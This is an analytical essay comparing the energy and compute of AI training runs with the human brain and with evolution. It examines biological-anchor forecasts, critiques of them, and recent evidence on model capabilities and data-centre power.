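Estimates for 2026 are rougher. Ostrovsky was still using Grok 4 as the example in July 2026. According to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, the largest run in Epoch AI's database as of August 2026 drew over 100 megawatts. At 100 megawatts, a 100-day run would use 240 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025. If that continued and runs stayed the same length, a 2026 run would use about 620 gigawatt-hours. These two estimates equal the energy used by the brain over about 70,000 and 180,000 childhoods.

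The final run is also only part of developing a model. Ostrovsky shows that final runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of three AI companies. If xAI is similar, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 gigawatt-hours.

The human side of the comparison is even more flexible.

| What counts as a person's training energy | Megawatt-hours over 20 years | How many would equal Grok 4's final run |
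| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthening and weakening synapses | 0.07 to 0.19 | 1.6 to 4.4 million |
| The whole brain | 3.5 | 88,000 |
| The whole body | 17.5 | 18,000 |
| All the energy an average American uses | 1,600 | 190 |

The first row comes closest to the energy used for learning itself. It applies Karbowski's figure for rats, 4 to 11% of the energy used for fast excitatory transmission, and assumes that transmission uses half of the brain's 20 watts. But a brain can't learn without also being active, just as a developer can't train a model without running it. The last row uses the national figures in Epoch AI's estimate, which include heating, transport and industry. They also count fuel that power stations lose as heat, while the figure for Grok 4 counts only electricity. Correcting for this difference might double or triple the 190.

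Hoogland (2022), in *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, traces the energy back to sunlight. Food captures sunlight two to three orders of magnitude less efficiently than a solar-powered device does, and Hoogland counts the difference against humans. One commenter called this "basically cheating." A plant's inefficiency has no bearing on how much computation a brain needs to learn, though it might matter for planning how to use farmland.

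Forecasters of compute have to separate the number of operations from the energy each one takes. If Grok 4's chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit rating, they performed about 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP in training. That is about 550 times the 6.3×10²³ FLOP that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs in 20 years. The brain also gets about 160 times as many FLOP from each joule. Multiplying 550 by 160 gives the 88,000-fold difference in energy.

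Only the 550 concerns the amount of computation, and it doesn't come from the energy data. Converting the childhood's 3.5 megawatt-hours into FLOP requires the brain's FLOP per joule, which is its FLOP per second divided by its 20 watts. The watts cancel, and the result is Cotra's lifetime calculation with 20 years in place of 32.

### Altman's comparison

OpenAI's Sam Altman made the comparison famous on February 20, 2026, at an event in New Delhi during the India AI Impact Summit. Asked about AI's electricity use, he replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. He counted 20 years of food, plus the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model and a human each use to answer a question, and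 that AI had probably already caught up by that measure.

The remark drew criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient because humans take '20 years'* makes the most specific objection, that Altman counts a person's whole life and training but leaves out the model's training. The Mainstream's *Sam Altman defends AI energy use, compares ChatGPT efficiency to humans* (2026) also reads him as comparing one ChatGPT answer with a 20-year-old's lifetime energy use, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reads him as comparing only the energy that a person and the model each use to answer.

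If Altman meant only the energy used to answer, he is probably right about short pieces of writing. For a 250-word page, a chatbot used about 56 times less energy than a brain. If he meant to include the person's upbringing but not the model's training, TweakTown's objection is correct. That comparison would favor AI by about ten million to one, using Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per request, but a person keeps using the same upbringing for decades.

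Even counting the food a person eats while growing up, Grok 4's training run used as much energy as 18,000 people's bodies use in 20 years. Including our ancestors reverses the result. If 100 billion people each lived for 20 years, their brains used about a million times as much energy as the training run. However, those people also produced the language, mathematics and science in the model's training data, so their energy counts towards the model's learning as well as a person's. Including it therefore can't show that either is more efficient.

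### Spreading the cost over many copies

A better defense of AI's training energy is that a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as the hardware allows, while each person needs a separate upbringing. The energy used in training can therefore be amortized, or spread over everything the copies do.

If someone works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, the 3.5 megawatt-hours their brain used while growing up comes to about 44 watt-hours per hour of work, more than twice what the brain uses during that hour. Training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, which would average out to the same amount per hour after 7 billion hours of equivalent work. About 800,000 copies working around the clock at human speed would do that much work in a year. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, so a model with that many users would need to do seven hours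 of work for each of them. Including the energy used by the experiments behind the final run would raise this to at least 28 hours per user.

These numbers are low for a widely used model, though developers may replace it within a year or so, and a person's education lasts much longer. The calculation also assumes that the model can do the same work as a person, since running more copies wouldn't make up for work it can't do.

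A commenter on Hoogland's post argued that even a single upbringing is the wrong unit for rare skills. One training run of MuZero, a game-playing system, reliably produces a world-champion-level player of Go, chess and shogi. Producing one human Go champion requires at least tens of thousands of children in full-time Go schools, and the champion declines after five to ten years. At 3.5 megawatt-hours each, 10,000 childhoods would take 35 gigawatt-hours, a ninth of the energy used in Grok 4's training run. Another commenter replied that even professional Go players also learn to cook and file taxes, so it is unfair to attribute all of that energy to Go. The first commenter's argument works for elite performance in one narrow field, but is much weaker for skills that nearly everyone acquires.

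Amortizing a training run over many copies doesn't reduce the compute requirement in a forecast, because the developer has to complete the entire run before the first copy exists. But the prospect of many copies makes the run worth more, so it can raise the amount a developer is willing to spend.

### Adding up evolution

Cotra's evolution anchor treats all of animal history as the brain's training run. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation:

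10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The first neurons appeared about a billion years ago, which is closer to 3×10¹⁶ seconds, so the rounding lowers the total by a factor of three. The average animal in this calculation is about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, because such animals far outnumber larger ones. All of human history adds only about 6×10³⁴ FLOP, less than a millionth of the total, assuming a hundred billion brains running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 20 years each.

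This estimate covers only the computation neurons did and doesn't include their energy use. If worms' neurons performed as many FLOP per joule as the human brain, the estimated 10²⁵ FLOP/s would take 200 gigawatts. For comparison, the brains of the 8 billion people alive today use about 160 gigawatts.

### Starting from sunlight

Ege Erdil proposed a check that doesn't require counting animals. Sunlight powers nearly all life, so it limits how much computation evolution could have involved. Multiplying about 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight by a billion years and dividing by the Landauer limit gives about 10⁵⁴ bit erasures. But the estimate usually attributed to Erdil is 10⁴⁵ FLOP, nine orders of magnitude lower.

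Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* explains the gap only in general terms. Brains operate far above the Landauer limit, for example, and most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt give the sizes of his corrections. Erdil started with 4×10²⁴ joules a year and a temperature of 3 kelvin, roughly that of deep space, and then made four reductions.

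| Step | Reduction, in orders of magnitude | Total over a billion years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erase bits at the Landauer limit at 3 kelvin | | 10⁵⁶ erasures |
| Use the temperature of Earth's surface, about 300 kelvin | 2 | 10⁵⁴ erasures |
| Allow 100 to 1,000 erasures for each FLOP | 2–3 | 10⁵¹ to 10⁵² FLOP |
| Allow for physical systems that operate well above the limit | 4–5 | 10⁴⁶ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP |
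| Leave out energy that evolution didn't use | 2–3 | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶ FLOP |

The last three steps account for the nine orders of magnitude. Erdil's 10⁴⁵ is toward the upper end of the final range, which is sensible for an upper bound. The corrections are rough judgments. For example, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* assumes only about ten erasures for each 8-bit FLOP, which would raise the total by one or two orders of magnitude. But Forethought describes the best possible machine, and real digital multipliers erase hundreds or thousands of bits.

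Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the energy that a human brain, or a whole human body, uses for each FLOP. They reasoned that this should still give an upper bound, because people get more computation from a joule of energy than the average joule of sunlight produces. Their results are 6×10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2×10⁴⁰ using the body's. Their best guesses are much lower, at 9×10³⁷ and 2×10³⁷.

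The stated method doesn't produce these numbers. Erdil's 4×10²⁴ joules a year comes to 4×10³³ joules over a billion years. At the central estimate for the brain, 5×10¹³ FLOP per joule, that is 2×10⁴⁷ FLOP, about three million times Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound. The body's 10¹³ FLOP per joule gives 4×10⁴⁶, also more than two million times too high. Ahuja and Schmidt must have applied another large reduction that they don't state in their report. They do note that much of the sunlight never went into processing information, so the missing factor may be the share of energy that reached nervous systems.

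A three-million-fold reduction would be reasonable. Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* cites an estimate that photosynthesis captures about 3,000 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), which is about one part in 1,300 of Erdil's energy budget. To account for the rest of the reduction, nervous systems would have to use about one part in 2,500 of that captured energy. They would if animals ate a tenth of it and their nervous systems used 0.4% of what they ate.

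Using the brain's efficiency also gives up the main advantage of Erdil's approach, which is that it needs no model of neurons. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds rise a hundredfold.

### Which energy counts as evolution's training

Winfield, a roboticist, estimated the energy that powered organisms' bodies over the course of evolution. The upper bound is all the energy photosynthesis has captured since it began, about 5.7×10¹² exajoules. The lower bound counts only the populations on the direct line from single-celled organisms to humans. Winfield puts this at about 8,000 exajoules, but every entry in the table of results is ten times too high, and multiplying out the inputs gives about 800.

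Even with the stated figure, the two bounds differ by almost nine orders of magnitude, mostly because they include different organisms. Winfield thinks we can't know how much of Earth's life was necessary for humans to evolve, since species shape each other's environments. People depend on flowering plants, for example, and many of those depend on insects. At the body's FLOP per joule, the corrected lower bound is 8×10³³ FLOP, which is smaller than Cotra's median for the medium-horizon neural network anchor. The upper bound is about 6×10⁴³ FLOP, which is hundreds of times larger than the evolution anchor.

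Life looks far more efficient under an even broader definition of computation. The Santa Fe Institute divides the biosphere's rate of computation by the energy arriving in sunlight and concludes that life computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than supercomputers. By contrast, dividing Cotra's 10²⁵ FLOP/s by Erdil's energy budget gives only about 8×10⁷ FLOP per joule, thousands of times less efficient than the chips that trained Grok 4. The institute presumably also counts the chemistry inside cells, such as copying DNA and building proteins.

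None of these estimates isolates the energy spent on learning. In evolution, learning means changing genomes through births and deaths, while an animal's brain activity over its life is closer to running a model than to updating one. Counting only the energy used by neurons therefore leaves out part of the process, but counting all the energy in the food chain includes much that never affected which genes survived.

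The neuron count also leaves out the environment, which a developer would have to simulate in order to repeat evolution on a computer. Sempere (2022) suggested in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* that this omission could make the anchor too low. One commenter estimated that 4×10²⁴ FLOP/s, less than half of what Cotra allows for neurons, would provide about one high-end graphics card for every ten-by-ten-meter square on Earth. Giving each worm its own card would raise the total by about seven orders of magnitude. Simulating every atom would take far more computation, 10⁶⁰ FLOP by one estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt cite. The energy in sunlight doesn't set an upper limit on the energy such a simulation would need, because simulating a process can take much more energy than the process itself.

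Accounting for luck could also raise the figure. Intelligent observers only exist where evolution succeeded, so evolution may have produced intelligence unusually quickly on Earth. In the model Erdil uses, evolution has to pass N improbable steps, and the chance of passing them all in time T is proportional to Tᴺ. If only one planet in 10²⁰ succeeds in ten billion years, making success likely on a given planet takes about 10^(20/N) times as long. That is a factor of 100 for ten steps, but ten billion for two. Ahuja and Schmidt summarize the possible correction as up to six orders of magnitude. There might also be no correction, since apes became humans too quickly for that transition to have been one of the improbable steps, and much of what matters for general intelligence may have developed during it.

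The energy calculations are too uncertain in both directions to settle the value of the evolution anchor. Erdil defends 10⁴⁵ FLOP only as an upper bound, and several people in the discussion of Sempere's post treat Cotra's figure the same way. Cannell objected to Erdil that any theory based on evolution's total computation fails to explain the success of deep learning, which has needed far less computation. Erdil replied that ten years of progress isn't strong evidence against a requirement near 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Cannell's objection is stronger against using the anchor as a central estimate than against using it as a ceiling. Cotra gives the anchor only 10% of the weight, so replacing 10⁴¹ with Ahuja and Schmidt's 2×10⁴⁰ would barely change the overall forecast.

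### Matching a model to a bee

Hoogland argues that AI already learns far more efficiently than evolution did. He matches a model with an animal whose brain performs about as much computation, then compares the computation used to train the model with the computation evolution used to produce the animal. GPT-3, from 2020, uses about 10¹² FLOP/s, similar to a bee's brain. Animal nervous systems had performed between 10³⁸ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP by the time social insects appeared about 150 million years ago, while GPT-3's training took about 3×10²³ FLOP. Hoogland calls this a gap of 15 to 22 orders of magnitude, although these figures give 14.5 to 20.5.

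The main problem is that evolution's total hardly depends on the animal. By the time social insects appeared, 850 million of the billion years had passed, so a bee's total is 85% of a human's. The human brain performs about a thousand times as much computation as a bee's, but its evolutionary total is only 18% higher. If training a human-level model took the same fraction of the human total as training GPT-3 took of the bee's, it would need only 18% more compute than GPT-3, a level developers passed years ago.

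Another commenter preferred to compare training with one animal's lifetime of learning, and to treat the genome as equivalent to the code developers write before training. A worker bee that lives for six weeks performs about 4×10¹⁸ FLOP at 10¹² FLOP/s. Training GPT-3 took almost 100,000 times as much computation, so comparing the same model and animal this way favors biology instead.

Hoogland replied that Cotra's lifetime anchor for humans is still four or five orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. But that figure includes Cotra's large upward correction for the expected shortcomings of AI, and this correction shouldn't count toward the brain's own computation. Without it, a human lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training compute.

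## Whether energy comparisons carry over to learned systems

AI developers train a large language model on examples until it does the work well, rather than copying the brain's cells. The model's units are much simpler than neurons. Forecasts that the brain's efficiency implies a long delay assume that the work takes as much computation as neurons perform, whatever method a machine uses, or that nobody could use a machine until it was nearly as energy-efficient as a brain, or both. Neither assumption fits the AI of late 2026 well.

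### From an efficiency gap to a delay

Krauss (2015) calculated his 120-year delay in *What, Me Worry?* by allowing three years for each of the 40 doublings in efficiency that separated a 10-terawatt computer from a 10-watt brain. He also doubted that engineers could achieve so many doublings without "essentially changing the way computers compute."

Sandberg disputes Krauss's pace, citing research showing that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would cut the wait to 63 years. Krauss's endpoint is a bigger problem than his pace, because his 40 doublings bring the machine down to 10 watts, and people could use it long before then. A 10-terawatt computer would have to become only 10,000 times more efficient to run on one gigawatt, about what the largest AI data center can draw today. That takes 13 doublings, or about 40 years at Krauss's pace and 21 at Sandberg's.

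The 10-terawatt figure is also hard to justify. Sandberg mentions the Titan X, a graphics chip of the time that used 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP. At that efficiency, 10 terawatts would support 2.5×10²³ FLOP/s, over 30 times the Landauer ceiling for the brain, assuming one bit erasure per FLOP. That much computation seems necessary only for simulating the brain's biology in great detail.

Krauss doesn't explain where his figure comes from, but Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan of the NeuroLinx Research Institute do explain theirs. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, they estimate the power that a superintelligence would need as

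power = E × f × G × s

Here E is the power of one brain, f is how many times less efficient computers are, G is the number of brains the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. The estimate uses 12 watts for E and 8 billion for G. It uses 3 for s because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. With f at 2.7×10¹³, the machine would need 7.8×10²⁴ watts, about 45 million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Surpassing a single brain would take 9.7×10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

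The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its cells and molecules. A simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to compute one second of activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one at the same slow speed would take 2.7 gigawatts. Simulating it at the speed of a real brain would take about 30,000 times as much power, or 8×10¹³ watts.

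Dividing that by 12 watts gives an f of 6.8×10¹². Stiefel and Coggan's figure is four times higher because they calculated the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts as 9×10⁸ instead of 2.25×10⁸.

The result varies greatly with the inputs. Stiefel and Coggan's preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, used only 8 million brains, assuming that about 1% of people mainly plan and coordinate, and that they spend a tenth of their lives doing it. It also used a slowdown of 300,000 instead of 30,000, apparently by mistake, since eight hours is about 30,000 seconds. E is 12 watts and s is 3 throughout the table.

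| Assumptions | Brains to match | f | Watts | Multiple of US generating capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published paper, all of humanity | 8 billion | 2.7×10¹³ | 7.8×10²⁴ | 6.5 trillion |
| Preprint, planners and coordinators | 8 million | 2.7×10¹⁴ | 7.8×10²² | 65 billion |
| Published paper, one brain | 1 | 2.7×10¹³ | 9.7×10¹⁴ | 810 |
| Preprint, one brain, with a less literal emulation | 1 | 2.7×10¹¹ | 9.7×10¹² | 8 |
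| One brain, less literal emulation, arithmetic corrected | 1 | 6.8×10⁹ | 2.4×10¹¹ | 0.2 |
| One brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, on Rubin chips in a data center | 1 | 52 | 1,900 | 1.6×10⁻⁹ |

Stiefel and Coggan suppose that the less literal emulation might be a thousand times more efficient because it leaves out precise biological detail. They write that this would reduce the energy problem without solving it. But it would bring their published figure for one brain below US generating capacity, even before the arithmetic is corrected.

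Most of the remaining difference comes from the assumption that an AI has to do as much computing as a detailed simulation of neurons. At the speed Stiefel and Coggan give for the Blue Brain computer, simulating a whole human brain in real time would take about 4.4×10²³ FLOP/s, hundreds of millions of times Carlsmith's central estimate. Stiefel and Coggan call their efficiency figure a lower bound because the simulation leaves out many processes in the cell. That bound applies only to simulating a brain completely, not to doing the brain's work in some other way.

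In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) repeat the earlier result and apply it to AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research. They consider the progress that the scenario attributes to its fictional system Agent-4 "very likely physically impossible" on current chip designs because of energy use alone, but they offer no new calculation to support this. Their main recommendation, more research into brain-inspired chips and algorithms, would be reasonable even if the equation were wrong.

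### The same task at a different level

Sandberg was replying to Krauss, but his argument applies to both forecasts. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that people and machines need the same energy for a cognitive task, because they can carry it out at different levels. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and a computer takes microseconds. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs 3.6×10¹⁸ FLOP in that hour, whereas a good sorting algorithm needs only about 10,000 comparisons. The person uses a great many neurons to read, remember and move each item, while the computer works directly on a compact list of numbers.

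Machines may also have shortcuts in learning. Some training methods use calculations that draw on a whole network at once. Sandberg points out that cells can't do these locally, although brains may approximate them. He mentions a system that learned to complete analogies from 1.6 billion snippets of text in 85 minutes, years faster than a child, but admits that such domains are small.

Sorting is an example that favors machines because people are so bad at it. There may be fewer shortcuts for tasks that brains evolved to do over a much longer time, such as seeing or walking over rough ground. Sandberg treats the brain's energy use as proof that a system that efficient can exist, but he thinks other systems could do the same work with far less energy or far more, so he doesn't claim that AI must use less energy than a brain. His reply therefore removes Krauss's reason for expecting a delay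 but doesn't provide another date.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this kind of objection. They agree that an AI doesn't have to copy the brain's structure, but maintain that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out." They argue that a car is nothing like an ox, yet both do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. In their view, a neuron's response to its inputs is too complicated for the simple units in artificial networks to replace. The response also depends on changing proteins, gene activity and other chemistry inside the cell. The best evidence for Stiefel and Coggan's view is probably the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues needed to predict one simulated neuron's behavior.

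Even for a physical task like pulling a cart, the work required depends on the wheels and the road. Physicists can calculate the least work needed to lift a load, but nobody has derived a minimum number of operations for proving a theorem or running a company. Stiefel and Coggan assume that such a minimum exists and is close to the number neurons perform. They also exclude successes in limited domains, such as writing and chess, and don't accept clever programs as a solution, so hardly any result could count against their view until a machine matched people at everything.

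### Whether 20 watts should have been enough

Yudkowsky objects to using the brain's resources at all to predict when AI will arrive, whether the predicted date is early or late. In his imagined dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, one character estimates that evolution took about 10⁴³ operations of computation and concludes that AGI isn't coming soon. Yudkowsky's character points out that the brain uses about 20 watts and asks whether we should therefore expect AGI as soon as engineers can "supply around 20 watts of power to computers," which they could already do in the 1940s.

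Yudkowsky argues that if matching the brain's use of computation were a valid way to forecast AI, matching its use of energy should work as well. The obvious objection is that machines use energy very differently from brains, but he replies that they will use computation very differently too. We see the difference for energy because we know how cells turn food into ATP and how transistors switch. He expects that anyone who knew as much about how brains and future AIs use computation would find the computation comparison just as hopeless. A forecaster who expects to reject the comparison after learning more should reject it now.

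This is a good argument against using watts to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, but a weaker one against using FLOP. If a developer moves a trained model to a chip that uses twice as much energy per FLOP, the model gives the same answers. If the developer uses ten times as many FLOP to train a larger version on more data, its answers usually improve. So there is reason to expect computation to limit what a learned system can do, but to expect the same of energy only because it limits how many FLOP the system can use.

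Much of Yudkowsky's argument still applies to the separate question of how many FLOP a machine needs to match a brain. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. The brain provides at most one data point about the computing power needed, and it was produced by evolution, which used very different methods. The 20-watt argument therefore refutes forecasts anchored to the brain's energy use, but only weakens those anchored to its compute. A forecaster can still use brain FLOP/s as a rough starting guess, with a wide range around it, and should give it less weight as measurements of real AI systems accumulate.

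How close an estimate from the brain comes is a poor test of whether it was based on the right resource, because the result can depend on the chip. A chatbot writes a page with about 56 times less energy than a brain uses and about 30,000 times fewer FLOP, so energy would have given the closer estimate for that task. On a chip ten times more efficient, the energy ratio would be 560 and the FLOP ratio would still be 30,000.

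Yudkowsky still considers the brain somewhat informative. He is confident that someone who really understood intelligence could match a human mind with fewer FLOP/s than the brain uses, so the brain's computation would be an upper bound on what that person needed. But he objects that nobody knows how far today's researchers are from that level of skill.

### Birds, airplanes and the right resource

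In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. He thinks the brain would look exactly as it does now even if a simple, wasteful network ten times its size were enough for transformative AI. A brain ten times larger would use ten times as much energy and make birth harder, and a longer childhood would give an animal more chances to die before reproducing. Evolution would therefore favor small, efficient brains that learn quickly whether or not engineers could manage without those qualities, so we would expect to find an efficient brain in either case.

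Kokotajlo uses airplanes as an example of an invention that succeeded without matching its natural counterpart's energy efficiency. But he found that comparing the power-to-weight ratios of engines and bird muscle would have given roughly the right date for powered flight. An airplane's engine has to be powerful enough for its weight to get the machine off the ground, and a stronger engine can make up for a clumsier design. Amogh Nanjajjar, a research assistant, collected the power and weight of historical engines for Kokotajlo. Powered flight arrived around the time engines matched bird muscle's power-to-weight ratio.

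Kokotajlo suspected this before he had the data, which makes it less likely that he picked the ratio because it fit. Still, flight is only one case, the data are incomplete, and many of the steam engine figures include the weight of a whole locomotive. He calls the precedent weak evidence and would like someone to study other inventions that have a counterpart in nature. Even so, the example counts against dismissing all biological anchors, because it suggests that they can work when they are based on a resource that limits the invention. Kokotajlo thinks the limiting resources for AI are the size of the network and the length of its training.

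He also explains that a good argument for delay would have to give reasons to think both that transformative AI needs some property of the brain and that developers won't achieve that property soon after they have enough compute. Energy efficiency isn't necessary, because a machine that used a thousand times the brain's power would still cost only about two dollars an hour in electricity.

Learning from few examples is a better candidate for an ability that transformative AI would need. An AI that has to run a company or lead an army can't practice millions of times, and its mistakes would do serious damage. If it learned slowly, the world might change before it became good at the job. Kokotajlo considered this a good argument but wasn't convinced. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need the energy efficiency of birds.

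### Two defenses of compute anchors

Cannell defends the comparison by arguing that AI and the brain use computation in related ways. AI researchers work by insight and experiment, very unlike evolution, but he argues that the route doesn't matter if both reach the same design. Anyone who fully reverse-engineered the brain would end up with its algorithms, and therefore with similar needs for computation. He thinks deep learning has partly reverse-engineered the brain.

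The strength of the correlation depends on how much of the brain deep learning has copied. Artificial networks borrowed the idea of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, and Cannell can point to image networks that developed features like those in visual cortex. But Chiel and colleagues stress how little an artificial unit has in common with a living neuron, and Sandberg notes that backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections, is biologically unrealistic. This partial copying supports a loose correlation between the FLOP that brains and machines need, but not between the energy they need, because researchers who borrow the brain's algorithms still run them on chips. Energy comparisons would carry over better if engineers also copied the brain's hardware.

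Karnofsky's defense of Cotra's model doesn't require AI to resemble the brain. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argues that the model estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI will become affordable. By then, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper bound on the date. A new kind of AI that needed much less compute would be consistent with this bound but would fit the median poorly.

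Karnofsky combined this with informal judgment to put the probability of transformative AI at no less than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He was reluctant to go higher partly because compute might not be the only obstacle. Developers also need suitable training data and ways to let an AI practice tasks that take months.

Yudkowsky answers that a compute-intensive method sets an upper bound only if it would work. He suspected that the exact GPT design of 2021, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design could well produce transformative AI, given enough compute and decades of further innovation. The same condition would apply to an upper bound based on Stiefel and Coggan's simulation, since nobody has shown that a computer running it would think.

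### The arguments and the AI of late 2026

AI companies rarely publish how much compute their models use to run, but a forecaster can estimate a rough upper limit from the training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as stating that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often considerably less, including the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the claim covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, so the largest could have used more.

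Training on a word fragment takes at least twice as much computation as running the model on one. Suppose that Anthropic trained a model on at least 10 trillion fragments, which is fewer than the roughly 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3. Running it would then take at most

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 5×10¹² FLOP per fragment

plus some extra for very long inputs. Even if the model produced 100 fragments a second, far faster than anyone talks, it would use no more than about 5×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is half of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and a twentieth of Cotra's median for a transformative model.

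Models in this class can do long pieces of skilled work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models succeed half the time at tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The tasks had checkable answers, and most were in software. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁰ FLOP in 27 hours. An agent that processed a million fragments per attempt and needed two attempts would use at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. The million is only a guess, but the agent would have to process ten times as many fragments to use as much compute as the brain.

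These numbers are very hard to reconcile with the idea that skilled intellectual work takes as much computation as simulating neurons. At 4.4×10²³ FLOP/s, Stiefel and Coggan's simulated brain would use 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as an entire training run, in less than four minutes.

Krauss's method of setting a date is no more reliable. The longest tasks that models could complete in half of their attempts took people about an hour in March 2025, so the length doubled nearly five times in 20 months. At 40% a year, chips would have become only about 75% more efficient over the same period. The comparison is rough because the new test includes harder tasks than the old one, but chip efficiency clearly didn't determine how fast the models improved.

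The record also favors Karnofsky over Yudkowsky on whether language models would soon stop improving. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's history of pretraining loss. OpenAI had already released its own, which goes back to GPT-3.5. Loss has kept falling at both companies. This is an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's prediction, because he was writing about the exact GPT design and the training methods of 2021. Developers have since changed both and now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

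Yudkowsky looks right about the importance of knowledge. By the estimate used earlier, xAI used about 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP in the final training run for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than a third of that. Better methods must have made up the difference, and nobody could have predicted from measurements of the brain how quickly those methods would come.

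Methods may now be improving faster because AI helps to develop them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. It is still some evidence against Chiel and colleagues' claim about AI 2027, because current chips already run AI that speeds up AI research, though by far less than Agent-4 does in the scenario.

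Chiel and colleagues have a better case when they point to what models still do badly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgment may depend on computation inside neurons that artificial networks leave out. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. If that is the main obstacle, developers need better ways to train models on judgment, which chips as efficient as the brain wouldn't provide.

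## Working an energy estimate through to a date

Energy limits AI by limiting how many FLOP a developer can perform in a training run:

training FLOP = power × time × delivered FLOP per joule

A data center that draws one gigawatt for 100 days uses 8.6×10¹⁵ joules. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, that is enough for about 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times what recent frontier training runs used. Hardware that matched the central estimate of the brain's efficiency, 5×10¹³ FLOP per joule, would get about 4×10²⁹ FLOP from the same electricity.

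The best sites can deliver close to 10¹² FLOP per joule in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has the peak computing capacity of 1.1 million H100 chips. Its computing hardware can draw 946 megawatts. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, that comes to about 9×10¹¹ FLOP per joule, not counting the energy used for cooling.

A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP may be possible soon. Epoch AI projected that, if trends held, the largest run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s within two years. At 40% utilization, those chips would take about 100 days to perform 10²⁸ FLOP at 16-bit precision, or half as long at 8-bit.

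### How much power developers have

Three sites are near or above the gigawatt in this example. Epoch AI ranks New Carlisle first, at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 and then OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts. These figures are the most the computing hardware could draw, which is more than it usually draws. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

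Developers split sites between many jobs, so a gigawatt site doesn't imply a gigawatt training run. The largest known run draws a little over 100 megawatts. According to Poleg, that is about twenty times what GPT-3's training drew in 2020, which works out to growth of about 65% a year.

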